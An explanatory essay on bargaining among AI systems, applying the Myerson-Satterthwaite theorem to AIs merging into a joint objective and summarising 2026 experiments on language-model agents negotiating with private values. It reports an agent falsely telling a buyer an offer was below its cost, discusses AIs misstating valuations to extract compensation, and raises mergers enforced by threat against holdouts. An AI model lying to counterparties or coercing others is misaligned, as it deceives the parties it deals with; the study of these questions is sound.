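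Suppose several AIs are considering whether to adopt a joint objective. Merging would give each AI a gain or loss equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2 units of energy, and the winners can compensate the losers. An AI that would gain can pretend that it would lose 1 unit and demand compensation. In a large group, its claim is unlikely to change the decision, so it risks little by lying.

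In the accounting from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an AI that gains *v* has a virtual value of *v* − (2 − *v*), or 2*v* − 2. Without a subsidy, the average virtual value can't be negative when the merger goes ahead, so the average gain per AI in those cases must be at least 1. Across all cases, the average gain is only 0.5. Two AIs often have an average gain high enough to meet this condition, but in a larger group the average is nearly always close to 0.5.

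| Number of AIs | Chance that merging is efficient | Highest possible chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 8% |
| 20 | Over 99% | About 1% |

A single joint objective resembles the unanimous decision more than the market, because every party gets the same successor. The resemblance is closest when the AIs disagree about something they can't divide, such as whether to preserve the Earth or how much risk the successor should take. If they only want resources for separate goals, such as making paperclips and making thumbtacks, they are mostly bargaining over private goods. They could trade those in a market and use the quotas for the rest.

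Even then, one holdout can block a merger that requires everyone's consent. A group could avoid this by merging without the holdouts and excluding them from the benefits. Economic models of shared goods suggest that exclusion can make agreement likely even in large groups, because anyone who pretends not to value the good then risks losing access to it. But an AI left outside might have to face the merged AI alone, which would change its disagreement point, so a merger that looks voluntary could depend on a threat.

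### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents built on language models bargain when they have private values. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, copies of the same model negotiated with each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain. The researchers varied only what each agent knew about the others.

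They used three settings:

- In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two resources in 90 different markets, with up to eight messages per negotiation.
- In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of one item over two, four or six messages. The researchers used 15 pairs of values, all of which allowed a profitable trade, and let each side start once.
- In the auction, three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously, in 30 different markets.

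At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values. At the middle level, they also had partial information, such as how the other agent ranked the resources or whether a profitable price existed. At the highest level, they knew everyone's exact values. The bargaining score below is 1 for an agreement that splits the gain equally, less than 1 for an unequal split, and 0 for no agreement.

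| Setting | Model | Partial information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining over six messages, score | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining over six messages, score | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
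| Auction, share of possible gains | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auction, disclosing exact values reduced total gains for nine of the ten models. Sellers asked for more once they knew how much buyers could pay, most buyers offered less, and their prices no longer met. The same problem arises when two AIs each demand 60% of a prize. Private information can't explain the loss, because the agents had none left. The result suggests that disclosure can backfire if the parties haven't first agreed on what to do with the information.

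A test by Erdogan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added a mediator, another copy of the model instructed to maximise the total gain, which proposed a trade that both agents had to accept. When the agents negotiated directly, all four models tested did better with partial information than with exact values. When the mediator knew the exact values, it came close to the maximum total gain. However, the researchers gave it those values, so it never had to get them from agents with a reason to lie.

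The bargaining game comes closest to the Myerson–Satterthwaite model. The agents knew that each side's value was equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 100. For that range, even the best mechanism produces no trade when the total gain would be less than 20. In a third of the test cases the gain was 15 or less, so even rational agents with no further information might have failed to trade.

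One negotiation between two different models shows how this happens. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. It later rejected 26 too, and both sides got nothing. The false claim cost the seller a small profit here, but it might have earned a higher price from a buyer who valued the item more.

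Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a smaller study of two Llama models, with 30 trials per model in each condition. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. An even split would have given them 75% of the highest possible total value. The agents averaged between 68% and 84%, depending on the model and how much structure the protocol imposed, so at best they got only part of the gain from each taking the good it preferred.

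The same study tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. One model's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 trials, while the other's did only once. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty may not carry over to the agents that use it. The evidence for strategic lying is weak, though, because the second model's bids were only about 1% too low on average, some were too high, and the right bidder won every time. In a third task, three agents had to divide up chores and succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials, partly because the set-up was flawed.

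Neither study measures the limits that the theorems set for superintelligent agents. Some of the failures were mistakes. In the bargaining game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a loss-making offer, usually after concluding in its reasoning that it should reject it. More capable agents should make fewer such mistakes. But current models may do better than the theorems allow for rational agents, because they sometimes reveal information that a more strategic agent would hide. Greater skill could therefore raise or lower the total gains.

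The trading game offers weak evidence for the second possibility. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 captured over 97% of the gains when they knew only how the other agent ranked the resources, and did worse once they knew its exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna captured around 70% with only the rankings and improved with exact values. The models that were good at finding efficient trades apparently used the extra information to claim a larger share. This pattern didn't hold in more complex markets. With ten resources, exact values helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. Erdogan and colleagues also ran every model at low reasoning effort, and their agents couldn't inspect each other's code or make commitments that depended on it.
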